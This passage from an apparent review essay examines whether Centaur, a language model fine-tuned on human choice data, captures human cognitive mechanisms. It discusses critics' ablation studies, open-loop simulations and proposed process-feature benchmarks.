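The critics mostly accept the first premise. The second can be true but of little help, because an experiment may lack the cases that distinguish one mechanism from another. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur was not severely tested, so it is unclear whether it accounts for many of the effects that matter to psychological theory. In the blame example, accidents and failed attempts are the severe tests.

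The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the weakest. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, describe an "ascription fallacy", in which someone takes human-level behaviour as evidence of human-like computation and then explains the machine's outputs with theories developed for people. They argue that very different internal organisations can produce the same responses, so we can't identify the mechanism from the responses alone.

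They also tried to demonstrate this on the two-step task, a game in which a player picks a rocket, lands on one of two planets and then picks an alien who may give them treasure. They gave reference material about the game to language models that had not been fine-tuned on Psych-101. The best of these had an NLL of about 0.54 on people's choices, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for a standard cognitive model. But the material included what each alien would give on the current turn, which participants could not know before choosing. When the researchers removed that information from two of the systems, their NLLs rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing.

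This control makes the result poor evidence that ordinary models can do what Centaur does. The probabilities also came from counting repeated replies, so the scores are only loosely comparable. But the control makes the result a better counterexample to the third premise, because the systems came fairly close to people's choices by using information that people didn't have.

Evidence from brain scans doesn't establish that a model that answers like people also works like them. Centaur's activations predicted human brain activity somewhat better after fine-tuning, but Orr and colleagues think this reflects the structure of the task, which both a brain and a successful model have to track. Da Pelo and colleagues prompted language models to write out activity levels for 14 brain regions, and the best model's answers had an average correlation of about 0.93 with real scans. The prompt included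 an example profile, and they acknowledge that copying its general shape may explain part of the match. Their test differs too much from the Centaur analysis to refute it, but it does show that a high correlation with brain scans can be easy to get.

Orr and colleagues also argue that a theory of cognition should rule some things out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, for example, but a model like Centaur could learn to predict such people if the data contained them. If Centaur had predicted human choices no better than chance, it would be unclear which claim about the mind had failed. They conclude that Centaur "isn't even wrong". This is a strong objection to treating Centaur as a theory, and it also undermines the third premise, since we learn little from a model's fit to human behaviour if the model is flexible enough to fit almost any regular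 behaviour.

### What the defenders can say

One reply appeals to functionalism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960. Functionalism defines mental states by what they do, not by what they are made of, so on this view it doesn't matter that Centaur consists of matrix multiplications. That is a good answer to anyone who demands a replica of the brain, but it supports the argument from fit less than it may seem to, because in Putnam's version a state's role includes its relations to other internal states as well as to inputs and outputs. A functionalist of this kind can ignore the material and still ask for shared causal structure at the algorithmic level.

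Da Pelo and colleagues accept that a useful model has to leave things out, so part of the disagreement is about which level to choose. They scored Centaur against four structural requirements for the two-step task and found that it met only one, keeping earlier information available. One failure was that Centaur's parameters do not change while it plays. A functionalist could reasonably object that the algorithm needs a running estimate of each option's value, which a network with fixed weights might carry in its activations. Da Pelo and colleagues based that score on how Centaur is built and trained, but swapping a suspected value estimate between two game histories would be a more direct test.

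Another reply is that prediction is a legitimate scientific aim, whatever the mechanism. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* accepts that Centaur's approach limits interpretability in exchange for the promise of more general predictions. Orr and colleagues agree that Centaur could be useful for prediction, for instance in disaster planning or medicine, provided errors aren't too dangerous or conditions are stable. Bowers and colleagues answer that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation, which is the main goal of cognitive science. The two positions are compatible, because someone who wants only forecasts doesn't need a conclusion about mechanism. But mechanism still affects where the forecasts hold. The outcome-only model could forecast well in other cases and still fail on attempted crimes.

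The most interesting reply is that a model can help to explain behaviour without being the explanation. Scientific regret minimisation uses an accurate but opaque model to find predictable responses that a simpler theory misses. A response that neither can predict may be noise, but if the opaque model predicts it and the simpler theory doesn't, the theory is probably incomplete.

Centaur's developers tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They prompted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning language model, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The developers turned this rule into a formal model and measured its fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises poor predictions and extra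 parameters. Lower scores are better, and the rule scored 181.7 while Centaur scored 72.5.

The developers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but backing from a more reliable expert. Replacing the strict two-step rule with a weighted average of the two strategies lowered the AIC to 71.7. This human-readable model was as accurate as Centaur.

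This partly answers the complaint that Centaur offers no theoretical insight. A new experiment would be a better test of the weighted rule, since the misses that suggested the rule came from this one. The method also doesn't need the disputed third premise. Centaur only has to predict well enough to separate noise from a missing pattern, and the small model that people wrote with its help provides the explanation.

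### Why training on the fit makes the inference weaker

Once someone has trained a model on human choices, the training itself can explain a good fit, as Da Pelo and colleagues point out about Centaur. Bayes' rule shows how much this can weaken the evidence. The odds that a model has a similar mechanism, after we see a good fit, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(good fit | similar mechanism) / P(good fit | different mechanism).

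Suppose we initially give a model a 20% chance of having a similar mechanism, which is odds of 1 to 4. If nobody has trained it on human choices, the probability of a good fit might be 0.9 with a similar mechanism and 0.1 without one. A good fit is then 9 times as likely with the mechanism, and seeing one raises our estimate to 69%. After training, the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.8. The ratio is then about 1.2, so the same fit raises our estimate from 20% to only 23%. These numbers are invented, but in general, a good fit is weaker evidence of a similar mechanism when training is better at producing that fit with or without one.

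The problem can extend to measures that nobody used as a target. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicts well how long people take to make it, and its developers took this as evidence that it captures more than choices. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that the uncertainty is computed from the same choice probabilities that were trained to match people's. People tend to be slower when a choice is more uncertain, so accurate probabilities would predict response times even if the model reached them in an entirely different way from people.

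Evidence is stronger when training did not help the model produce it. If a model trained only on neutral stories and intentional harms gave about 1.5 tokens to accidents and 3 to failed attempts, that would rule out the outcome-only explanation.

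## Training on millions of human choices

Centaur is the best-known attempt to improve a human-likeness score by training on it. Binz, Akata and colleagues tested it on new people and new experiments in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), and it did well on most of them. It did less well when other researchers let it play through experiments on its own.

### Psych-101 and Centaur's training

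Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur, covers 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript contains one person's whole session, including any feedback. In one experiment, people choose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4. In another, they look at tarot cards and predict whether it will rain.

The developers chose experiments that had public trial-by-trial data and could be described in text without losing much. Most of the data therefore concern learning and decision-making. The developers acknowledge that the data are strongly biased towards participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

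They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They left those weights fixed and trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices that sit beside the large ones. Where a layer of Llama turns an input X into XW, the same layer in Centaur computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where α is a constant and training changes only L₁ and L₂. L₁ has eight columns and L₂ has eight rows, so they hold far fewer numbers than W. If W were 8,000 by 8,000, it would contain 64 million numbers and its adapter 128,000. In total the adapters added 0.15% to the number of weights.

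The loss was the negative log-likelihood of the human responses alone. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. When the developers trained for longer, the model overfitted. Oh and Gobet note that the published training script specifies five passes, which suggests that the developers kept an early checkpoint, which would be a mild form of selection.

### New people and new experiments

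Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models from the psychology literature, each suited to particular kinds of experiment. They then ran three harder tests on experiments outside Psych-101. The table gives the average NLLs, which are comparable only within a row.

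| What was new to Centaur | Responses | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 992,867 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The people and the cover story | 9,702 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The people and the number of options | 510,154 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The people and the subject (logical reasoning) | 99,204 | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

In the first row, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 to the choice a person made, compared with about 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the cognitive models. Fine-tuning improved Llama's predictions in every experiment. The developers also tested three versions of Llama that others had fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions or reasoning. None predicted people better than the base model, so the gain came from the human data, not from fine-tuning in general.

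Centaur's developers report that it beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment, but the published scores, reprinted by Oh and Gobet, show two exceptions, a grammar test and a slot-machine game called the horizon task. The developers also gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that this put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Centaur can use a participant's earlier choices to detect that someone is unusually cautious, for example, and adjust its later predictions.

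One of the developers' own checks suggests that this matters a lot. In two experiments, one on risky gambles and one on choosing between sooner and later payments, they had Centaur predict each response without the rest of the session. It then predicted only as well as the cognitive models. Its lead in those two experiments apparently came from using the session rather than from a better general account of how people make such choices. The check may be slightly unfair to Centaur, which had trained only on full sessions.

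The new cover story replaced the spaceships in the two-step task with magic carpets. Centaur's advantage over Llama was 0.12, nearly as large as the 0.14 it had on new people in familiar experiments. So what Centaur had learned about this game can't have depended much on words like "spaceship" and "alien", although the structure of the game was the same.

The second test used a game called Maggie's farm, in which people choose repeatedly between three options that pay out differently. Psych-101 has similar games with two options and with more than three, so this one fell between cases Centaur was trained on. The cognitive model scored 0.98, close to the 1.10 expected from guessing. Its parameters came from a two-option game and didn't transfer, so the gap of 0.20 between Centaur and Llama is more informative than Centaur's large lead over the cognitive model.

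For the third test, the developers had deliberately kept all studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101. The questions came from a 2021 study that used items based on the US Law School Admission Test. The same study supplied the grammar test in Psych-101, which Oh and Gobet describe as a mixture of five-option questions and numerical self-assessments. If the logic test had the same layout, part of Centaur's gain may have come from knowing the format, including how people tend to rate their own performance. Centaur would still have transferred what it learned to new material, but that material would be less new than the developers' phrase "entirely new domains" suggests.

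Six further experiments covered moral dilemmas, economic games, everyday behaviour, two kinds of learning about naturalistic stimuli and a long sequential decision task. Centaur predicted people significantly better than Llama did in all but the sequential decision task, where the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

When Binz and colleagues assembled the larger Psych-201 dataset, they tested Centaur again on tasks outside its training set. Centaur outperformed its base model by an average effect size of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. Fine-tuning on human choices therefore improved the model's forecasts even for experiments it had never seen. The size of the improvement is still quite uncertain, since two standard errors either way gives a range from 0.08 to 0.48.

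### Predicting a choice and producing one

In every test so far, the model's input included the person's real choices up to the point of prediction. To predict someone's 51st choice, Centaur is given the first 50 and their outcomes. In an open-loop simulation, the model makes the first choice itself, the experiment returns an outcome, and the model makes its next choice based only on its own previous choices and their outcomes.

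Namazova and colleagues use a simple rule to show how far the two can diverge. Suppose a person plays two slot machines for 100 trials. Machine A pays out 80% of the time and machine B 20%, but the rates swap after trial 50. The person chooses A for the first 55 trials and B for the remaining 45, so they choose the better machine 95 times.

Now take a rule that repeats the previous choice with probability 0.95 and ignores payouts altogether. There are 99 choices with a previous choice to repeat, of which 98 are repeats and one is a switch. The rule's average NLL on them is

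[98 × (−ln 0.95) + 1 × (−ln 0.05)] / 99 = (5.03 + 3.00) / 99 ≈ 0.08.

Guessing would give 0.69, so the rule looks like an excellent model of this person. When the rule generates choices on its own, it starts on a random machine and switches about five times in the session, at times unrelated to the payouts. On average, it chooses the better machine only half the time.

The experiment tests whether people notice the swap, but noticing affects only one choice in 99. A better rule that also predicted the switch, with a probability of 0.95, would score 0.05. Predicting the switch therefore improves the score by only 0.03. Centaur's average lead over Llama is 0.14, so in an experiment like this one, a gain of that size could arise without any progress on the ability the experiment tests.

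Predicting a person's choices is easier than playing alone because the person does the adapting. Once they have moved to B, the transcript records it, and the rule is wrong once and then right again. A model playing alone has only its own choices to go on. If it misses the swap, its history begins to look like that of someone who prefers A, which may lead it to give A an even higher probability. Centaur was trained only on histories that people had produced, so it had no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

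### Centaur playing alone

Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur both ways on three tasks. The first was the game just described, with a single swap after trial 50. Psych-101 includes a similar game with several swaps.

They did not use human data for this task. They simulated 32 players with a Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of learning from reward. The simulated player keeps an estimate V of each machine's value, starting at 0.5. After each turn it updates the estimate for the machine it chose,

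V ← V + 0.5(r − V),

where r is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. It then chooses A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2.5(V_A − V_B)]).

If V_A is 0.8 and V_B is 0.2, the player picks A 82% of the time. One unrewarded turn on A halves V_A to 0.4 and lowers that probability to 62%. A second lowers it to 50%, so this player adapts quickly when the machines swap.

Centaur predicted the simulated players' choices better than Llama did, but when each model played alone, Llama came closer to the simulated players' pattern. Centaur's own choices shifted only weakly after the swap. In some sessions it settled on the first machine and never left it, and in others it kept switching between the two, apparently at random.

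The experiment doesn't quite establish that training on human choices improved the score and damaged the behaviour. The Llama in this comparison was the instruction-tuned version, while Centaur descends from the base version, so the two differ in more than training on Psych-101. The data are also synthetic, so they can't show how far Centaur is from people. In earlier studies, people changed their choices within several trials of a swap, so the sessions without any change look unlike typical human behaviour. But some real participants may also fail to change, and a comparison with simulated players can't show how many.

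The second task, the horizon task, did use human data, from 31 participants. In each game, the experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the participant then makes either one or six free choices. People with six choices left more often pass up the machine that looks best and try the other, because they can still use what they learn, a pattern called the horizon effect. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a Rescorla–Wagner model did. But in open-loop simulation it did not show the horizon effect, and its share of good choices did not rise over the game as people's did.

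The prediction scores for this task come from only six test participants. The study is in Psych-101, so Centaur had probably trained on most of the 31 participants, and its predictions may look a little better than they should. That makes its failure in open-loop simulation more striking, because it had trained on the task and probably on data from these participants.

Centaur had not been trained on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which participants sort cards by colour, shape or number and work out the rule from feedback. The rule changes without warning. A specialised learning model predicted people's choices and reproduced their behaviour better than Centaur did. When Centaur took the test itself, it made many more errors than people did, sometimes sticking with an old rule and sometimes abandoning a correct one. Psychologists had designed the specialised model for this test, so its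 lead in prediction is not surprising, but Centaur's extra errors are harder to explain this way.

Centaur's developers had run open-loop simulations of their own, with much better results. On the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points and people 52.78, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 in both groups. The developers tested whether the two averages were within 3 points of each other and found that they were (p = 0.02). Centaur also explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did.

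The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different statistics of the same behaviour. In an invented example, people pick the better machine 65%, 70%, 75%, 80%, 80% and 80% of the time over six free choices, an average of 75%. A simulated player who picks it 75% of the time on every choice would earn about the same, but wouldn't shift gradually from exploring to exploiting. A simulated player could also favour the unfamiliar machine as much as people do on average, without exploring more when more choices remain. Matching human earnings therefore can't rule out what Namazova and colleagues found.

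Average reward is a weaker test than the horizon effect, which is the pattern the task was designed to reveal. Many strategies earn about the same reward, and a margin of 3 points is roughly one standard deviation, so a noticeably unusual group of players could pass. The critics therefore have the better evidence on this task.

The developers' results on the two-step task are more impressive. In this task, some people repeat whatever was recently rewarded, while others plan ahead using their knowledge of which spaceship goes to which planet. Centaur's simulated players ranged from one strategy to the other, with mixtures in between, much as people did. Matching that spread is harder than matching an average. Namazova and colleagues did not test this task. In a third experiment, where participants guess the strategy of another player, Centaur was right 64% of the time about humans and 35%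 of the time about an artificial player. People in the original study were also more accurate about humans.

So Centaur sometimes produces human-like behaviour unaided, but we can't tell when from a good NLL. Bowers and colleagues, who dispute its standing as a theory, also say in *Centaur* that its behaviour becomes wildly implausible under some simple changes to an experiment. The improvement on new tasks in the Psych-201 study doesn't settle the question, because that study, too, scored predictions made from people's real histories.

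How much this matters depends on the use. The developers suggest testing experimental designs on Centaur before recruiting anyone, for example to find the design with the largest effect or to estimate how many participants a study needs. Centaur would then have no earlier human choices to base its predictions on, so a researcher planning a new study of exploration could get a badly misleading answer. Scientific regret minimisation is much less affected, because it uses only predictions of choices that people have already made.

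### Smaller models and other kinds of data

Oh and Gobet repeated Centaur's recipe on fourteen smaller models with 135 million to 14 billion weights. Their results differ clearly between the two kinds of held-out test. They focus on eight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and average over experiments, so their figures aren't comparable with the 0.44 above.

Model size made little difference to how well the models predicted the choices of new people in the Psych-101 experiments. The eight models had negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) between 0.509 and 0.537, where lower is better, and Centaur had 0.524 when Oh and Gobet ran it. Fine-tuning lowered the NLL by 0.188 on average, while going from the smallest Qwen3 model to one with more than twenty times as many weights lowered it by only 0.019. Each doubling of the training data also helped less than the one before, lowering the largest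 model's NLL by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008. However, every subset of the data included all 160 experiments, so these reductions show the effect of adding people, not new kinds of experiment.

On 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were not in Psych-101, the same eight models' scores spread out, from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models did better. All eight improved on their own base models by 0.08 to 0.12, about half their average gain on Psych-101. This is good evidence that some of what they learned applies beyond the training experiments, but the gain often did not make up for a weaker base model. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning on the new experiments, whereas all fourteen beat it on Psych-101. Someone who wants forecasts for a new kind of experiment may therefore do better with a large base model than with a small fine-tuned one.

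Not all 18 experiments were equally new. Two were versions of the two-step task and several others involved learning which option pays best, both of which are common in Psych-101. Oh and Gobet calculate how far each model gets from guessing towards perfect prediction,

(ln k − NLL) / ln k,

where k is the number of options. Fine-tuning moved Qwen3-14B from 25% to 38% on four experiments of the second kind. On seven miscellaneous experiments, mostly about language and attention, it moved from 41% to 49%. The gain was larger closer to the training data but didn't disappear further away.

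The averages also hide some losses. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the colour the word spells. Fine-tuning worsened one Qwen3 model's NLL on this task from 0.28 to 0.63, although larger models improved. Centaur scored 0.46 on one of the two-step experiments, compared with 0.25 for Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning. Six of the eight models also became significantly worse at school mathematics problems, by 5 to 25 percentage points. Centaur's developers found no such loss in their much larger model.

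Oh and Gobet review several projects in which other researchers changed the data or the training method. Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained Socrates on 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments, along with demographic profiles of the participants. Its two versions had average NLLs of 8.65 and 15.07 on Psych-101, far worse than the score of about 0.98 that guessing would give. Oh and Gobet attribute this to its different aim, which was to learn how a type of person tends to answer rather than how one person's choices develop over a session. That is probably part of the reason, but a model that divided its probability between the available keys would have to be confidently wrong almost every time to score this badly. It is much more likely that Socrates put nearly all its probability on text that wasn't a valid key press, in which case the test shows little about how well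 it predicts people's choices.

Be.FM, from Xie and colleagues (2025), was trained on behavioural-science papers, economic games and personality questionnaires. Oh and Gobet report modest gains on the parts of Psych-101 that overlap with its training. Across all the experiments, it averaged 0.99, slightly worse than the 0.92 of the Llama base model of the same size (lower is better). Be.FM started from an instruction-tuned model, which may explain some of the deficit. HumanLLM, from Lei and colleagues (2026), was trained on posts and reviews from Reddit, Twitter, Blogger and Amazon to predict individuals' behaviour, but Oh and Gobet did not score it on Psych-101.

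Zhu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on a narrower problem. Their model reasons in words about a pair of gambles, then estimates what percentage of people would choose each. The closer the estimate is to the actual percentage, the higher the reward. They trained the model on 13,102 pairs and kept 1,462 others for testing. According to Oh and Gobet, the reasoning improved its predictions. The test pairs were new but of the same kind as the training pairs, so this test is closer to Centaur's test on new people than to its test on logic.

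GeCCo, from Rmus and colleagues (2025), uses no fine-tuning. A language model reads some behavioural data, writes a small cognitive model as a computer program, and revises it according to how well it fits. In four areas of psychology, the resulting programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best models researchers had written by hand. Rmus and colleagues refitted the programs' parameters to the held-out data before evaluating them on it, so they tested the form of each program rather than a finished set of predictions. If one of these programs keeps choosing the wrong machine when it plays alone, a researcher can at least read the code and see why.

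## Whether the trained model is doing the task

Centaur reads the instructions and what the person saw, chose and received on each trial to predict their next choice. A low NLL doesn't show which of this information Centaur uses. Researchers can test this by removing information the task requires and scoring the model again. If people judge trees by their leaves, and a model predicts their judgements just as well without the descriptions of the trees, the model must be using something else. Poliak and colleagues did this for language understanding in 2018 with hypothesis-only baselines, in which a model had to predict whether a sentence followed from another sentence it never saw.

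Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, applied the idea to Centaur. When they removed the task from some experiments but left the person's earlier choices, Centaur still predicted the next choice better than cognitive models designed for those experiments. In other experiments they removed the earlier choices, and Centaur underperformed. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies between successive choices, and that it may have learned a shortcut. The evidence is narrow because the preprint covers only four experiments, two of them sequential, by Oh and Gobet's count.

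### Hiding the task from Centaur

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, also used four experiments but hid the task in three different ways. One experiment was a garden task, in which people see trees with different amounts of leaves and branches and learn which kind grows best in each of two gardens. They press one key to plant a tree and another to reject it, then see how many points they earned or missed.

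| What Liu and Ding did | What Centaur could still read | Result against the cognitive models |
|---|---|---|
| They removed the instructions. | Every trial, with what the person saw, chose and received | Centaur was better on all four tasks. |
| They replaced the instructions with a rule to answer J every time, whatever the surrounding text. | The same trials | Centaur was better on all four tasks. |
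| They removed everything except the choices. | A list of key presses | Centaur was better on two of the four tasks. |

Without instructions, or with the false rule, Centaur also beat the base Llama model on two of the four tasks. But on every task, its fit was significantly worse after any of the three changes than with the original text.

Liu and Ding reasoned that a model that understood the task would drop to about chance without the instructions, and would always answer J if told to. Since Centaur did neither, they conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They add that this doesn't invalidate the general approach. They also suggest that the original text may have helped partly because it resembled Centaur's training data.

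### What a good score without the task can show

The result without instructions is the easiest to explain. In a typical line from the garden task, a tree has level 4 leafiness and level 1 branchiness, the person rejects it and gets nothing, and accepting it would have earned 50 points. Someone who read a few dozen such lines could work out the game without the instructions. Centaur's score shows that the instructions are largely redundant when the model is given the trials, which is compatible with the model attending closely to the trials.

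The false rule is a poor test for a different reason. Centaur was trained to predict which keys people press, not to obey commands in the text. The rule is followed by a record of someone who often presses other keys, so a good forecaster should soon conclude that this person isn't following it. Only the first response is a fair test, because nothing has contradicted the rule yet, and an average over the whole session hardly reflects that response.

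The result with choices alone is the hardest to explain away. A list of key presses contains no trees, gardens or points, so Centaur can't have used them. On two tasks, it still beat cognitive models built for the experiments. This is good evidence that some of its lead over those models can come from the choice sequence.

That is less impressive because the cognitive models were weak on these tasks. The table gives the published NLLs with the full text, as Oh and Gobet reprint them.

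| Task | Options | Guessing | Cognitive model | Base Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines with related payouts | 30 | 3.40 | 2.76 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| Judgement from several cues | 9 | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Garden task | 2 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Learning across several tasks | 3 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Liu and Ding chose the four tasks on which Centaur best captured human behaviour. These are also the four on which it had its widest leads over the cognitive models, and a lead can be wide because the cognitive model predicts poorly. Liu and Ding expected a model without the task to score near chance and worse than the cognitive models, but no model could do both in the garden task, because guessing would beat the cognitive model there. In the game with 30 slot machines, a rule could match the cognitive model by narrowing each choice to about 16 equally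 likely options. Knowing which machines a person had just tried might well be enough for that.

### Removing the text piece by piece

A fairer yardstick is the model's own improvement over guessing, and how much of it survives when information goes missing. Oh and Gobet measured this with a retention score,

R = (ln *k* − NLL after removal) / (ln *k* − NLL with the full text),

where *k* is the number of options. R is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing. They tested eight of their own smaller models, which they had trained by Centaur's recipe, on 27 experiments.

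| What the models could read | Average retention |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The usual sentences, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of what people saw and received | −0.12 |
| The choices, with a line saying which responses were possible | −0.26 |

If a model had an NLL of 0.45 on a two-option task, where guessing gives 0.69, these retention scores would put its NLL at 0.49 without the instructions, 0.72 with vague phrases and 0.76 with choices alone. The instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found, but the models depended heavily on what people saw and received. Xie and Zhu recovered accuracy from choices alone in their two sequential experiments, but this did not hold on average across the 27 experiments.

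Oh and Gobet conclude that neither the choice history nor the arrangement of the sentences is enough to explain their models' performance. They also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. The fine-tuned models' predictions barely changed in the first, where people picked the odd one out of three objects and the order of the trials carried no information. The predictions did change in the second, where people chose between payments at different times and each offer depended on the previous answer. The odd-one-out result is more informative, because shuffling the payment offers produces sequences the experiment could never have generated, and any model might react to those.

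The negative retention scores mean that the models put too much confidence in wrong answers, since a model with no useful information can score zero by giving every option the same probability. This probably happened because the stripped text looked unlike anything in training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar text and not from the missing information. The same problem affects Liu and Ding's finding that Centaur did best with the original text. A model's sharp drop in score without the task therefore doesn't show that the choices contained too little information to predict from.

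### How much past choices give away

Training a separate model on choices alone avoids this problem, because that model never had any other input in training. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) did this with simulated players, whose decision rules were known exactly. In one game, the players had 200 turns on four slot machines with slowly drifting payouts. One group chose purely by reward, keeping a running estimate of each machine's value and picking the machine with the highest estimate, except for a 10% chance on each turn of picking at random.

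Xie fine-tuned the base Llama model on these players using a method like Centaur's. The version that saw the rewards had an NLL of 0.392, and a separately trained version that saw only the choices had an NLL of 0.475. Guessing gives 1.386, so the choice-only version kept 92% of the improvement over guessing, even though the players had based their decisions only on rewards. Choices give clues about rewards, because a player who keeps returning to one machine has probably been winning on it. The choice-only version also did better than four simple rules, including one based on how often players repeat their last choice. Its score doesn't show whether it inferred something about the rewards or used other patterns in the choices.

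So a model can predict well without information that the players relied on, which is not a fault if the model is only meant to forecast. But if Centaur predicts people well from their choices alone, that doesn't show that they paid little attention to their winnings.

Xie then tested whether models that did see the rewards responded to them as the players would. Xie kept each player's recorded choices but replaced the rewards with another player's, which broke the connection between choices and rewards without changing the form of the text. The table shows the results for players who chose purely by reward.

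| Predictor | NLL with the real rewards | Increase with another player's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The players' true rule | 0.356 | 2.067 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.392 | 0.194 |
| Small recurrent network | 0.412 | 0.458 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 0.463 | 0.084 |

Llama predicted the players almost as well as their true rule did, but swapping the rewards hurt its predictions less than a tenth as much as it hurt the rule's. Llama had evidently learned to rely on the players' choices. A simple reward-learning model predicted worse than Llama, with an NLL of 0.556, but its probabilities changed more like the true rule's after the swap. This trade-off did not appear in a second game, with rewards laid out on a grid, where Llama both predicted better than the simple model and responded more like the true rule.

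This is a more serious problem for Centaur's defenders than good predictions from choices alone. A model that sees the rewards but relies mainly on the choices could predict recorded histories very well and still adapt poorly when it plays by itself. Centaur showed this pattern in the game where the better machine changes halfway through. But Xie trained new models on simulated players and did not test Centaur, so the connection is only plausible. With real people, researchers also have no known rule for working out how much a model's predictions should change.

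### A control without language

The recurrent network and the Transformer in that experiment were trained on symbols for choices and rewards, with no language at all. The recurrent network still came within 0.02 of Llama, a model with 70 billion weights trained on a great deal of text, so language can't have helped much in that game.

The same comparison on human data would best show what Centaur's score from choices alone means. Researchers could train a small network only on people's choices in Liu and Ding's four tasks and test it on new people. If it matched Centaur's score, patterns in choice sequences would be enough to explain that score. They could then train a second network that also receives the stimuli and rewards as plain codes. If that network matched Centaur with the full text, Centaur's ability to read would be adding nothing measurable by NLL on these tasks. If Centaur clearly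 did better than both networks, it would be gaining something from the language or from its training on other experiments.

To separate those two explanations, researchers would also need a version of Llama fine-tuned only on the same four tasks. They should train a version of each model on the reduced input, so that unfamiliar text doesn't distort the comparison.

A control for Centaur would not be hard to build. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) describes recurrent networks that learned to predict people's next responses from the task, their earlier responses and the feedback. The networks reproduced several human patterns, such as adapting after payouts reverse and making more errors as a memory task gets harder. The control would need versions of these networks trained without the task or the feedback.

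### Matching Centaur's fit without its training

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to match Centaur's fit on the two-step task without its training. The best of their five systems used Llama 4 Maverick, and the others used GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

Da Pelo and colleagues are too generous in calling the gap between Centaur and the best system negligible. They call it that because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), but the test was approximate, and failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two models are equal. The gap of 0.028 is also nearly a quarter of Centaur's advantage over base Llama on this task. The other four systems were significantly worse than Centaur.

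The way the researchers estimated probabilities adds more doubt. They collected 150 replies for each of 300 human decisions and counted how many matched the person's choice. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, to zero. Replies at that setting are usually almost identical, yet for every decision at least one of the 150 matched the person's choice. Something other than the usual sampling must have varied the replies, so the counts may not reflect the probabilities the models would assign.

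The good fit also depended on knowing in advance what each alien would give. The comparison therefore doesn't show that general models, using only what people knew at the time, can predict people as well as Centaur can.

It also doesn't show that they can't. The systems had instructions to consider only the reward scheme when choosing, so removing the outcomes left them with little information to base a choice on. Base Llama, an older model that could read people's earlier choices and rewards, predicted better than the newer systems did without the outcomes. To find out whether Centaur's fit depends on training with human choices, researchers would have to give newer models the same transcripts that Centaur reads.

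## Training on behavioural signs of human process

In some games, Centaur predicted people's choices well but played quite differently from people when it made its own choices. Namazova and colleagues therefore called for standard benchmarks of the behaviour models generate on their own. These benchmarks could use process features, such as how often a player repeats a choice after a win or keeps using a sorting rule after it has stopped working.

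Comparing finished answers is no longer a very demanding test of human-likeness. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes Turing tests in which judges identified suitably prompted language models as human as often as they did real people. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) use the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak equivalence, where two systems produce the same outputs, and strong equivalence, where they also use the same algorithm and basic operations. They think strong equivalence is too much to ask of a brain and a computer. They propose a standard in between, based on features of the process, such as trying something, failing and revising. Matching these features is harder than matching answers, but it doesn't establish that the systems share an algorithm.

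### Thirty short tasks

In May 2026, Milena Rmus and colleagues at Roundtable Technologies reported a comparison of process features in people and machines. They gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to three AI agents, which completed 150 runs. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. One task was a CAPTCHA, the picture grid websites use to block bots, and the other 29 came from cognitive psychology.

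Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, the team's own summary, reports that people and agents did about equally well on the CAPTCHA. But they differed in the order of their clicks, how often they changed direction across the grid, and how often they selected too many squares.

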